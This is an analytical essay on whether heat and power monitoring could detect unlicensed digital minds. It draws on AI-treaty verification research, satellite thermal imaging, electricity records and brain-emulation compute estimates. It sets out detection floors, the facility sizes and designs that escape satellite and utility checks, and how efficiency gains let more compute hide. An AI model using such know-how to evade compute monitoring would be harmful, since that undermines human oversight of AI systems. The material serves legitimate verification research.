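# Could reversible and low-energy computing hide digital minds from heat and power detection?

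## What a heat and power check for hidden minds would do

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It could be an emulated brain (a simulation detailed enough to think and behave as a particular brain did) or an AI system held to have a mind. No society has yet had to decide how many such minds may run at once. A society that set a limit would need a way to find unlicensed minds, and it could search for the computers running them by the electricity they draw and the heat they give off. The less energy a mind needs, the less such a search can rule out, and the energy needed falls as computers improve.

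### Why a society might limit running minds

The case for a limit starts with how easily digital minds can be copied. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that anyone with spare hardware can copy software exactly and quickly. A copy of an adult mind is immediately an adult. Owners would keep adding hardware as long as the copies' work paid for it, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations do in centuries. Owners would also be tempted to break a limit, because they would profit from every extra copy that earned more than it cost to run.

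Shulman and Bostrom consider how this growth would affect basic income and voting. If digital minds have as good a claim to a basic income as humans, an equal stipend would fall below what a human needs to live on, towards the much lower cost of running a digital mind. If every mind has a vote, control passes to a digital majority. They then ask what societies would do if humans could reproduce this way, with anyone able to pour garden debris into a reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably restrict the practice, perhaps by requiring a bond that covers the child's needs or by issuing permits under a quota. Someone who duplicated himself might have to share his one vote with his duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with these powers, they may be acceptable for digital minds that have them. They grant that the same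 restrictions would infringe reproductive liberty if applied to humans as they are now. Their argument therefore depends on how fast digital minds can multiply, and it doesn't justify treating them worse for being digital.

Bostrom and Shulman later added a reason that concerns the copies' own welfare. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), they note that a firm or state producing minds for profit may feel none of a parent's sympathy, and they want regulation to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough.

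These reasons do not apply equally to minds that stay hidden. A hidden copy would have to come forward to collect a stipend or vote, and a register of licensed minds could then expose it, although by then its owner might have secretly made so many copies that the state would have to accept them. Mistreatment, however, requires no contact with the outside world. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could create, imprison and abuse a mind invisibly within a single computer, and they suggest that digital minds may need something like child protection services. A search meant to prevent cruelty must therefore meet a much higher standard, because even one hidden mind matters, whereas a state worried only about its elections might tolerate a few hundred.

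Whatever its purpose, the limit has to count the copies that are running now. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one run. A stored file produces none. They also recommend that developers permanently store enough information to reconstruct the most advanced current AIs, so that later generations could revive them, and they suggest spending something like 0.1% of the cost of running an AI on this. A society that followed this advice would have large, lawful archives of minds that are not running. A tape or a switched-off drive keeps its contents without drawing power, so such an archive gives off almost no heat. Once someone runs a stored mind, the computer draws power for as long as the mind runs. A heat and power check therefore cannot count stored copies or warn that someone is about to start them.

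Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a mind, including privately owned computers. They describe an inspector, itself a digital mind, that would have full access to the machine, report whether a crime is under way, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Their account doesn't involve heat or electricity, but an inspector has to know where the machine is, and a physical search for heat or power use could find it.

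### Where the electricity goes

Energy is measured in joules, and one joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. A kettle draws two or three thousand watts while it boils, and a megawatt (MW) is a million watts.

An operation is one step of computing. The word can mean switching a single logic gate or doing a whole arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, which takes a great many gates, so a figure "per operation" means little without knowing which kind it refers to. The energy per operation is the number of joules a computer turns into heat for each step, calculated by dividing its power by its speed. A machine that draws 1,000 watts and performs 10^15 arithmetic operations a second uses 10^-12 joules per operation, averaged over everything the machine does.

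Energy does not vanish, so for any computer over any stretch of time:

electricity in = heat out + energy leaving in other forms + change in energy stored inside

A computer that has warmed up and runs steadily stores no extra energy over an hour, so the last term is zero. The middle term is very small. Some energy leaves as signals in network cables, light from indicator lamps, and the noise and moving air of fans, but most of it turns back into heat within the room. The results of the calculation carry away almost no energy. Unlike a lift motor, which puts part of its electricity into raising a weight, a computer does no such work on the outside world, so one that draws 1,000 watts warms its surroundings about as much as a 1,000-watt heater. The electricity that drives the cooling pumps and chillers also ends up as heat, so the balance holds for the whole building.

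Engineers and analysts routinely rely on this balance between electricity drawn and heat released. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI treaties, considers a facility with the computing performance of 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips built for AI work. It puts both the facility's electricity draw and the heat it must remove at about 10 MW. Both figures derive from the same Nvidia data sheet, so their agreement is not independent evidence for the energy balance, which is already well-established physics.

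Because energy is conserved, a power meter and a thermal camera measure the same flow at two points, one where it enters the building and one where it leaves. A meter on the public grid misses electricity that a site generates for itself. A thermal camera records infrared radiation from surfaces, which an analyst must convert to temperature and then to watts. This is difficult when the heat leaves spread over a large area or in flowing water. Even though the heat must be there, a sensor may not be able to distinguish it from other sources of warmth.

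### Proposals written for AI treaties

Several research groups have proposed heat and power checks, all for international agreements on AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model), including infrared imaging from satellites or aircraft and monitoring of electricity use. It cites a precedent from economics, where researchers compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were too high. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining satellite and aerial images, including infrared, with inspections of suspect sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes surveillance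 of power grids and also of off-grid generation, because grid meters would miss some of the power that a hidden site uses.

Using these methods to look for unlicensed minds is an inference from the proposals, and finding a building would prove less than it does under a treaty that limits data centres. An undeclared data centre violates such a treaty whatever it computes, but it violates a limit on minds only if it runs unlicensed minds. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that facility-level power data can help to reveal undisclosed data centres but give an observer very little information about the computations inside. They add that even detailed power readings from equipment within a data centre cannot yet be used to identify the workload reliably. A hidden site full of minds may therefore look like a hidden site that mines cryptocurrency,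 and a licensed data centre that replaces other work with more minds than its licence allows may look exactly as it did before. Heat and power can only lead an inspector to a machine, so they are most useful for finding undeclared machines.

The step from energy to computing does apply to a search for digital minds. Wasil and colleagues reason that anyone who can measure the total energy reaching a data centre can convert it into an approximate number of arithmetic operations, though they caution that measurements this coarse may catch only large violations. A search for minds would also need a way to infer minds from operations.

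### The number of minds a check leaves open

Every check has a detection floor, the smallest continuous power at which it reliably finds a facility. Every digital mind has a cost in watts, the total power needed to run one instance at its intended speed, with memory, networking and cooling included. Dividing one by the other gives the number of minds that a single site could run just below the floor:

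hidden minds = detection floor / watts per mind

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above 10 MW. If a mind needed 1,000 watts, a figure chosen only for illustration, a check with that detection floor could miss up to 10,000 minds at one site. To rule out even one, the floor would have to be below 1,000 watts, which is less than a kettle draws, and ordinary homes and workshops have many loads that size.

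The check sets an upper limit on how many unlicensed minds could be running at one site. It does not estimate how many exist, which might be none. A neighbour or a chance image may still reveal a facility below the detection floor, but finding nothing below that floor is not good evidence that nothing is there. Harack and colleagues describe the general difficulty that a verifier often has to search exhaustively through the ways something could be happening to establish that it is not. Somebody with twenty sites, each under the floor, could run twenty times as many minds as somebody with one, so a limit for a whole country also requires evidence about how many such sites there can be.

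The words "at its intended speed" matter because a mind's speed affects both its experience and its power draw. Bostrom and Shulman take subjective time to be proportional to the speed of computation, so a mind running at a tenth of the usual speed experiences a tenth as much time in a calendar year. If the machine uses a fixed amount of energy per operation, that mind also draws about a tenth of the power. The same 1,000 watts could support either one mind at full speed or ten at a tenth of that speed, with the same total subjective time. The power figure would not distinguish these cases, which matters for a law that counts minds but not for one that counts subjective time.

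Watts per mind depends on how many operations a second the mind requires and how much energy the hardware spends on each, including overheads. Better hardware lowers the energy per operation. A more efficient computer draws less electricity and gives off correspondingly less heat, and the power and heat sensors measure this drop correctly. But the sensors' detection floor stays the same, so more minds fit below it. If the energy per operation falls to a tenth and the overheads fall with it, the 10,000 minds in the example become 100,000. Scher and Thiergart, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, put the growth of chip performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the number of minds that fit below the floor would rise roughly tenfold in five years, with no change in the sensors and no effort by anyone to hide. To keep the number at 10,000, the sensors would have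 to detect facilities that draw a tenth as much power.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion about treaties. In their analysis, enforcement means controlling the chips already under supervision, keeping new chips from escaping it, and finding undeclared capacity. They expect the search to fail first as violations require less computing power, and they add that hardware progress packs the same computing power into smaller facilities. A limit on minds would be harder to enforce, because the treaties they examine set thresholds far above what a single chip can do, whereas a single mind might already be a violation.

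The fraction could also be far off, because errors in its two parts multiply. If the true floor could be ten times higher or lower than the best guess, and the power a mind uses could be a hundred times higher or lower, the fraction could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

In reversible computing, each step can be undone, so the machine need not erase information and can in principle recover most of the energy that an ordinary chip turns into heat. There is no known physical minimum on the heat a reversible step gives off, so watts per mind could fall far below anything possible for ordinary chips. The number of minds under a fixed detection floor could rise by the same factor.

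Judging that possibility requires estimating each part of the fraction. The detection floor comes first because it depends on sensors and buildings that exist today. The computing needs of a mind come next, since they are used to convert watts into a number of instances. The third part is how far the energy per operation can fall, for both chips that erase information and reversible ones, at room temperature and in the cold. Running a mind without erasing anything takes extra memory and time, which pushes the watts per mind back up, so an estimate of how many minds could go undetected has to include that increase.

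## Setting the smallest facility that can be found

A search for hidden computers can miss a facility because its heat or power use is too faint for the sensor, or because thousands of ordinary buildings give the same reading. The smallest facility that can be found therefore depends on the surrounding buildings as well as the instrument. It also depends on access, because some checks work from orbit without anyone's consent, while others need a utility's records, permission to fly over the site or the right to enter it.

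### Estimating power from cooling equipment

The size of a data centre's cooling equipment indicates how much heat the site gives off, and so how much power it uses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts use this to map large AI data centres. They usually learn of a site from news, company announcements or older databases, then look for it in satellite images. They tell a data centre from a warehouse or factory by the combination of cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. In images whose pixels cover 30 cm or less, they can count the fans on each cooling unit.

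To turn fans into watts, they use a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates how much heat one unit can remove from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two further steps give the power of the site:

power of the computing equipment = heat capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total site power = power of the computing equipment × peak overhead ratio

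The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units must also remove. The peak overhead ratio adds the electricity the site uses for everything other than computing. Epoch AI normally sets this ratio at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. A detection floor applies to total site power, so a site drawing 10 MW with a ratio of 1.4 has about 7 MW for its computers.

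One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimates its cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, and the water flow stated in a permit converts to almost the same figure. Based on product specifications, the true capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half the estimate. Where Epoch AI had other estimates for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of them. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of these reference values, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent test. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

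The method works well on a known site but helps less with finding one. Epoch AI most recently estimated that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* gave the share as 15% in November 2025. The rest may still be visible from orbit, because the analysts concentrate on the largest sites and have been widening their search. They warn that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power, and that obscure ones may never appear in the news reports and databases where a search begins.

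Even large sites can lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centres and show none of the features analysts look for. Chillers, which cool a building's circulating water, are generally indoors if they are water-cooled. The smaller fans on air-cooled chillers are distinct only in images sharper than 30 cm per pixel.

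### Why the signs fade below 10 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size a data centre stops looking different from its neighbours. They compare facilities with the performance of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100 chips, which draw about 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW. The power needed for a given performance will fall as chips become more efficient, but cooling equipment depends on power, so power is the better measure of size here.

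At 10 MW, a facility needs tall arrays of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, and such towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a full array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is anomalous.

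At 1 MW, suppliers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers instead, which are long boxes that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices use the same equipment. Central chillers serve 3% of US commercial buildings, or about 30,000 in every million, and 19% of commercial floor space. The same share of smaller buildings, 3%, has a cooling tower, so rarity alone doesn't explain why the larger facility is easier to find. A 10 MW facility stands out because its cooling array is far too big for the building it serves, while a 1 MW facility has a chiller plant of ordinary size.

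A 100 kW facility fits inside a 12-metre container. Two to six cooling units inside it release their heat through outdoor condensers shaped like those of ordinary commercial air conditioning. Packaged air conditioners of this kind appear on 43% of US commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive external sign at this size. Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and in much finer detail, but only from the outside.

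The empirical support for the 10 MW figure comes from one piece of open research, a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's detection limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Four misses are also too few to establish that small sites are undetectable, because a classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

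Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. They argue that it shows detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that 10 MW is the smallest size anyone could detect. More effort might reveal smaller facilities, and intelligence agencies may have capabilities that open research does not reflect. However, finding every known data centre in a sample is easier than searching a country. If a program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to resolve a thousand false leads to complete the search.

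### Measuring heat from orbit

Thermal satellites can in principle show whether a building's equipment is running, but their images are much coarser than ordinary photographs. Zhang and von Hippel explain in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (2000) that thermal wavelengths are about twenty times longer than visible ones, so a satellite needs an aperture twenty times wider to resolve the same detail. Of the civilian sensors they examined, Landsat-7 had thermal pixels 60 metres wide and ASTER had ones 90 metres wide. ASTER was more sensitive and could detect a temperature difference of 0.2 °C.

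When a warm object fills only part of a pixel, the sensor records an average of the object and the ground around it. The object is detectable only if:

area of the object × its extra temperature ≥ area of the pixel × smallest detectable temperature difference

For ASTER, the right-hand side is about 1,600 square metres times degrees, so a 2,000-square-metre computing hall would have to be at least 0.8 °C warmer than its surroundings to be detected. A 12-metre container, with a roof of about 30 square metres, would have to be more than 50 °C warmer.

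Detection is harder in practice than this threshold suggests. Sunlight heats roofs and the surrounding land unequally, and wind cools a warm roof. Materials also differ in how readily they radiate heat, and Zhang and von Hippel calculate that a difference of little more than 1% looks the same to the sensor as a temperature difference of 1 °C. An analyst who saw a hall apparently 0.8 °C warmer than its surroundings could not safely conclude that computers were running inside.

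A satellite's thermal image would also hardly show the warm air that a data centre's air-cooled chillers blow out. Warm gas radiates mainly at wavelengths that the cooler air above it absorbs, so a plume shows up only where it contains water droplets. Wet cooling towers produce such plumes, but the air from air-cooled chillers is dry. For a site cooled this way, the satellite would have to rely on the warm surfaces of the building and its equipment.

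Newer satellites can take thermal images with smaller pixels. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal imagery, released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. Each pixel covers about 12 square metres, compared with 8,100 for ASTER, so a warm container would no longer blend into a field or car park. The company reports distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and says the image shows which parts of the site are active.

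This is a vendor's account of one very large site. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a report on the image, says the Riot Platforms mine at Rockdale uses 700 MW. That is seventy times the threshold at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. The report also says that the image was probably taken in 2023, because the satellite failed that December, and that SatVu planned to launch a replacement in 2026. The image is good evidence that a sharp thermal camera can show whether a known large site is running, but it does not establish how small a site the camera could find.

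Sharper thermal images also don't help distinguish a computing facility from other buildings that give off similar heat. At 100 kW, even a perfect image would show an ordinary warm air-conditioning unit. Repeated images might help, since computers need cooling on winter nights when most offices do not, but cold stores and supermarkets run their refrigeration then too.

### The experience with uranium enrichment

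Arms-control researchers have used thermal satellites to observe industrial plants for decades, and their results show how well detection works in practice for plants of several sizes. Zhang and von Hippel studied whether commercial satellites could confirm that reactors and uranium-enrichment plants had shut down. This was easier than searching for an undeclared building because they already knew where the plants were.

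Gaseous diffusion enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, which uses a lot of electricity. The plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, typically drew about 1,000 MW, and its roofs stood out clearly in a Landsat-5 thermal image from March 1994. They were fainter in an image from February 1991, probably because of a brisk wind.

A smaller diffusion plant at Lanzhou in China would have drawn about 86 MW at its final capacity. Its main building was 60 metres wide, half the width of a Landsat-5 pixel, and it did not show up in a thermal image from 1989. The plant may have been idle, or the sensor may have been too weak to detect it. Zhang and von Hippel expected the newer sensors to detect such a plant under most conditions.

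Photographs of water vapour above cooling towers gave another way to check whether a plant was operating. Commercial images with one-metre pixels could show the plumes from large plants, but their visibility depended on the local climate. Israel's Dimona reactor has an estimated heat output of about 70 MW, but the dry desert air could leave almost no visible plume, and Zhang and von Hippel thought a shutdown there would be difficult to verify. Dimona is well above 10 MW, so an outside observer who detects a facility of that size may still be unable to tell whether it is operating.

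Centrifuges later replaced gaseous diffusion. They spin the uranium gas at high speed and need roughly a tenth as much energy for the same enrichment. By Zhang and von Hippel's figures, a centrifuge plant at Almelo in the Netherlands would have released about 2 to 6.5 MW of heat over an area 120 metres square, or 150 to 460 watts per square metre. An ordinary American office building releases about 70 watts per square metre. Thermal images of Almelo and a sister plant in Germany, taken in July 1992, showed no convincing signal, either because the plants were idle or the heat was too faint.

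Pakistan's much smaller centrifuge plant at Kahuta would have used only 100 to 500 kW at its estimated capacity. Such a plant needs no cooling towers, and Zhang and von Hippel concluded that monitoring its operation with the commercial thermal satellites of the time did not seem possible. They thought pixels of about 20 metres were feasible, but a warm reading in one pixel would still have been far less convincing than the images of Portsmouth.

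Enrichment is therefore a clear case of efficiency weakening a heat signature. A diffusion plant needs about 1.5 MW on average to make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, the quantity that international inspectors treat as significant. At the energy use that Zhang and von Hippel give for centrifuges, the same output needs about 60 to 180 kW. This roughly tenfold drop brings the heat into the range where they could not offer a working satellite check. They concluded that satellites could supplement on-site inspection of enrichment plants but not replace it.

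Their results are more than twenty-five years old, and SatVu's pixels are far smaller than any they had, so the Almelo images and the estimated size of Kahuta are weak evidence of what the best current cameras can detect. The loss of visible cooling equipment is still a problem, however, and it matches what Koopmanschap and Barten describe for data centres between 100 kW and 10 MW.

### Searching electricity records

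A utility can look for computers without seeing the building. Most commercial customers use more electricity by day than by night, but a data centre draws a high and nearly constant load. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how an analyst could search billing or meter records for this pattern. Many other customers share it, including cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and factories that cannot stop overnight.

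A utility can easily notice a constant load of 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim (2023) that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed this size, which is probably an undercount because it misses some company-owned and Chinese facilities. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals have similar loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A utility's list of such customers would be short enough for inspectors to check each one, but they could not tell from the size of the load which customers were running AI, let alone digital minds.

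At 1 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten can only narrow the number of data centres to between about 1,325 and 30,000. Hospitals, hotels, refrigerated warehouses and supermarkets also have similar loads. At 100 kW, Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, but they count only buildings labelled as data centres. A constant load of this size would also be normal for a mid-sized commercial customer with refrigeration, telecoms equipment or round-the-clock operations, and the United States alone has millions of these. If a test wrongly flagged one in a hundred, inspectors would visit 10,000 innocent businesses for every million customers screened.

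More detailed power readings might separate some kinds of computing from other loads. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes looking for the rhythm of many chips training one AI model together. About once a second, the chips pause their calculations to exchange results, and their power drops by about 30%. A meter would have to take readings much more often than once a second to capture this rhythm. The tests use synthetic data. Ko and Zhu, whose model supplies the training pattern, could not check it quantitatively because operators keep measurements from whole facilities private. The method is aimed at training, and a mind that ran without synchronised pauses would not produce the rhythm.

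Electricity records can still narrow a search when analysts combine them with images. A building that looks like a normal warehouse may have unusual power use, and a site missing from the records may have conspicuous cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two checks as independent, but for innocent buildings this is only partly true. A cold store, for example, has both a constant load and large condensers, so both checks would flag it. Sensors that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions could help to settle individual cases, but they have to be near the building, so they cannot be used to search a whole country.

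The biggest difference between a limit on minds and an AI treaty is access. A foreign state can close its airspace and withhold its utilities' records, which leaves an outside verifier with satellites and intelligence. A government looking for unlicensed minds on its own territory could fly over any district and pass laws requiring utilities to share data and owners to admit inspectors. It could then use every check at once, but this would not reduce the number of ordinary buildings that resemble a small data centre.

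### Three working floors

The later estimates of hidden minds use three detection floors, each given as the continuous power of a whole site. These floors apply to sites whose operators are not trying to hide them, because Koopmanschap and Barten judge that with active concealment even facilities of 10 to 100 MW cannot be ruled out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips to relying on the detection of secret data centres, partly because small sites are hard to find.

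The first detection floor is 10 MW, for a search that relies mainly on satellite images. It deserves moderate confidence because purpose-built facilities of this size usually have conspicuous cooling, and Clymer's classifier missed none of those in its sample. The main reasons for doubt are that there is little evidence and that some large data centres have no visible fans. A thorough search should find most sites above this floor, but failing to find any would not prove that there are none.

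The second is 1 MW, which assumes a government that combines images with electricity records and can inspect the buildings it suspects. Confidence in this floor is low, because no published test shows such a search working, and the classifier missed the 1.2 and 3.2 MW sites in its sample. The number of inspections is at least manageable. A hundred teams that each inspected one site per working day could cover about 25,000 sites a year. That is close to the upper estimate for the number of data centres above 1 MW worldwide, though hospitals, hotels and cold stores would add to the list.

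No remote method has been demonstrated for the third floor, 100 kW. To find facilities that small, a government would need detailed metering of ordinary businesses and a right of entry on a very large scale. The same hundred teams would need forty years to visit one million customers. The 100 kW floor is therefore best treated as an optimistic assumption about a highly intrusive search. If a search by heat or power alone found nothing, that would be very weak evidence that no facility of that size existed.

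## Converting watts into running minds

The power that one mind needs is the product of two quantities:

watts per mind = operations per second × joules per operation

Engineers can measure the joules per operation of any existing computer. The number of operations per second that a human-like mind needs is much less certain, because nobody has yet run a working copy of a human brain. Serious estimates run from about 10^13 to 10^25, a trillionfold range. Much of the spread comes from disagreement over whether the computer must match only what a brain can do or also copy how the brain does it.

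### Matching what a brain can do

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked what computing rate would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and measured computation in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic operations on numbers stored as digits and an exponent.

His main method adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms. A simple version of the sum shows why the results vary so much. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which pass through connections called synapses. Suppose a brain has 10^15 synapses, each receives one spike a second, and the computer performs one operation per spike. The total is 10^15 operations a second. If the computer instead updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, the total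 rises to 10^19.

Carlsmith also scaled up from artificial systems that imitate the visual cortex or the retina, and he derived an upper limit from the brain's energy use. He gives the scaled-up figures less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible and thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at less than 10%. These are one researcher's judgements. He is not a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures. He also assumes that the right software has been written, which may be very hard to do.

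Showing that a given rate of computation is enough is easier than showing that no lower rate would be. The most efficient way to perform a task may not resemble the brain's way. An operator of hidden minds would have good reason to use whichever working program needs the least computation, so the rate that matters to a search could be well below 10^15.

### Copying how a brain works

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Carlsmith's range is for any program with human abilities, but an emulation of a particular person may need far more computing, depending on how much biological detail it has to include.

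Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, published by the Future of Humanity Institute. The least detailed level they gave a figure for treats the brain as 10^8 populations of neurons and needs 10^15 operations a second. Modelling each of 10^11 neurons as a unit that fires spikes raises this to 10^18. Dividing the neurons into 10^15 compartments and calculating the electrical behaviour of each takes 10^22, and adding the chemistry of metabolism raises this to 10^25. Tracking individual molecules would take 10^43.

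Sandberg and Bostrom describe these as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". Their figure of 10^18 for the spiking network doesn't match its inputs, since 10^15 connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 time steps a second multiply to 10^19. According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in the workshop behind the roadmap considered the levels at 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 most plausible. Most of these levels are far above Carlsmith's range, though they concern emulation rather than task performance.

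Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs. The simpler of their two cases uses neurons that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, which takes 4 to 40 operations per neuron for each millisecond of activity. The other divides each neuron into five compartments and models the ion channels that produce its spikes, which can take more than 1,000 operations per compartment for each millisecond. They conclude that emulating a human brain in either case would need a large computing cluster, but one no larger than xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 H100 chips have a theoretical peak of about 10^20 operations a second.

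Both cases omit glial cells, the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons, and the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories. An emulation that could never remember a new event would be a badly impaired copy of a person, so a complete one may require more computation.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that software that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, instead of at every time step, would need a few orders of magnitude less computing. The saving shrinks in dense, highly active networks, where keeping track of the spikes also takes a lot of computing. It is also smaller for detailed neuron models, whose internal state changes continuously.

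In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons gives a simpler estimate, in which one digital neuron and its synapses usually require 1 to 10 million operations a second. For 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second.

### Minds that are language models

Schons classes large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as simulations because they imitate human output without copying the structure of a brain. This classification doesn't settle whether such systems can have minds. If a society decided that some do, their computing rate would be much easier to calculate than an emulation's.

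A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies and adds once for nearly every parameter it uses, a parameter being one of the stored numbers that training has set. The rate is therefore about:

operations per second = 2 × parameters used per token × tokens per second

A model that uses 100 billion parameters and produces 50 tokens a second needs about 10^13 operations a second. One that uses a trillion parameters and produces 100 tokens a second needs 2 × 10^14. These examples are only illustrative, but they show that a language-model mind could run on far less computing than most brain emulations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The formula leaves out the computation needed to process earlier text, which grows with the length of that text.

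One loaded model can produce many separate streams of text at once, so lawmakers would have to decide whether the law counts models or streams. Counting each stream as a running instance fits Bostrom and Shulman's view that two runs of a program produce twice the experience of one. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given AI capability, which would let more minds of similar ability run on the same chips.

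### Today's watts per mind

The worked examples use a reference mind of 10^15 operations a second. Carlsmith considers this rate more likely than not to be enough, and it matches the least demanding level that Sandberg and Bostrom could estimate. A heavy mind of 10^18 operations a second represents an emulation with individual spiking neurons. Two of the three levels that the workshop participants favoured are at least 10,000 times more demanding than this, so the heavy mind is not the worst case.

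Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of the Nebraska data centre last updated in September 2026, estimates that the site has the computing power of 199,000 H100 chips. Its estimated peak rate is 3.93 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second, or about 2 × 10^15 per H100-equivalent. For 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, the Colossus figures imply about 10^15 operations a second per chip. A reference mind thus needs one H100-equivalent if it uses 16-bit arithmetic and about half of one if 8-bit is good enough.

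Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents comes to about 1 kW each, or about 10^-12 joules per 16-bit operation. The table applies this energy per operation to several possible computing rates.

| What the computer reproduces | Operations a second | Power for one mind | Minds under a 10 MW floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human abilities, low estimate | 10^13 | 10 W | 1,000,000 |
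| Reference mind | 10^15 | 1 kW | 10,000 |
| Human abilities, high estimate | 10^17 | 100 kW | 100 |
| Heavy mind | 10^18 | 1 MW | 10 |
| Electrical detail within each neuron | 10^22 | 10 GW | None at full speed |

If a mind needs 10^22 operations a second, it draws a thousand times the 10 MW detection floor, and today's hardware could not run it unseen at normal speed. An operator could stay under the floor by slowing it down a thousandfold, but one day of its experience would then take nearly three years. If 10^15 is enough, a single site could run about 10,000 minds without the same satellite search detecting it. Which figure is right depends on neuroscience and on a decision about which programs count as minds, so a better sensor would not settle it.

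### Memory, waiting chips and virtual surroundings

The table's figures apply to chips that always run at their peak rate, but real programs often leave chips waiting for data. A program that achieved a quarter of the peak rate would need four times as many chips to run the same mind. Power use would rise less than fourfold if the chips drew less power while waiting, but a switched-on chip always draws some.

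The one attempt at a human-scale brain model that Schons describes shows how large this gap can be. It ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, but the connections between them slowed it to 1/120 of real time. In theory, a heavy mind needs only 1,000 H100-equivalents to run at full speed. The chips may not have been H100s, and this early software was probably far from efficient, so the gap can't be used as a reliable correction factor. But it suggests that ten heavy minds in a 10 MW building is an optimistic estimate for today.

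Memory is also a constraint. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a spiking network of human size would need 8,000 terabytes. The supercomputer El Capitan performs 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second, fast enough for the heavy mind, but Zanichelli and colleagues put its high-speed memory at a little over 5,400 terabytes. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

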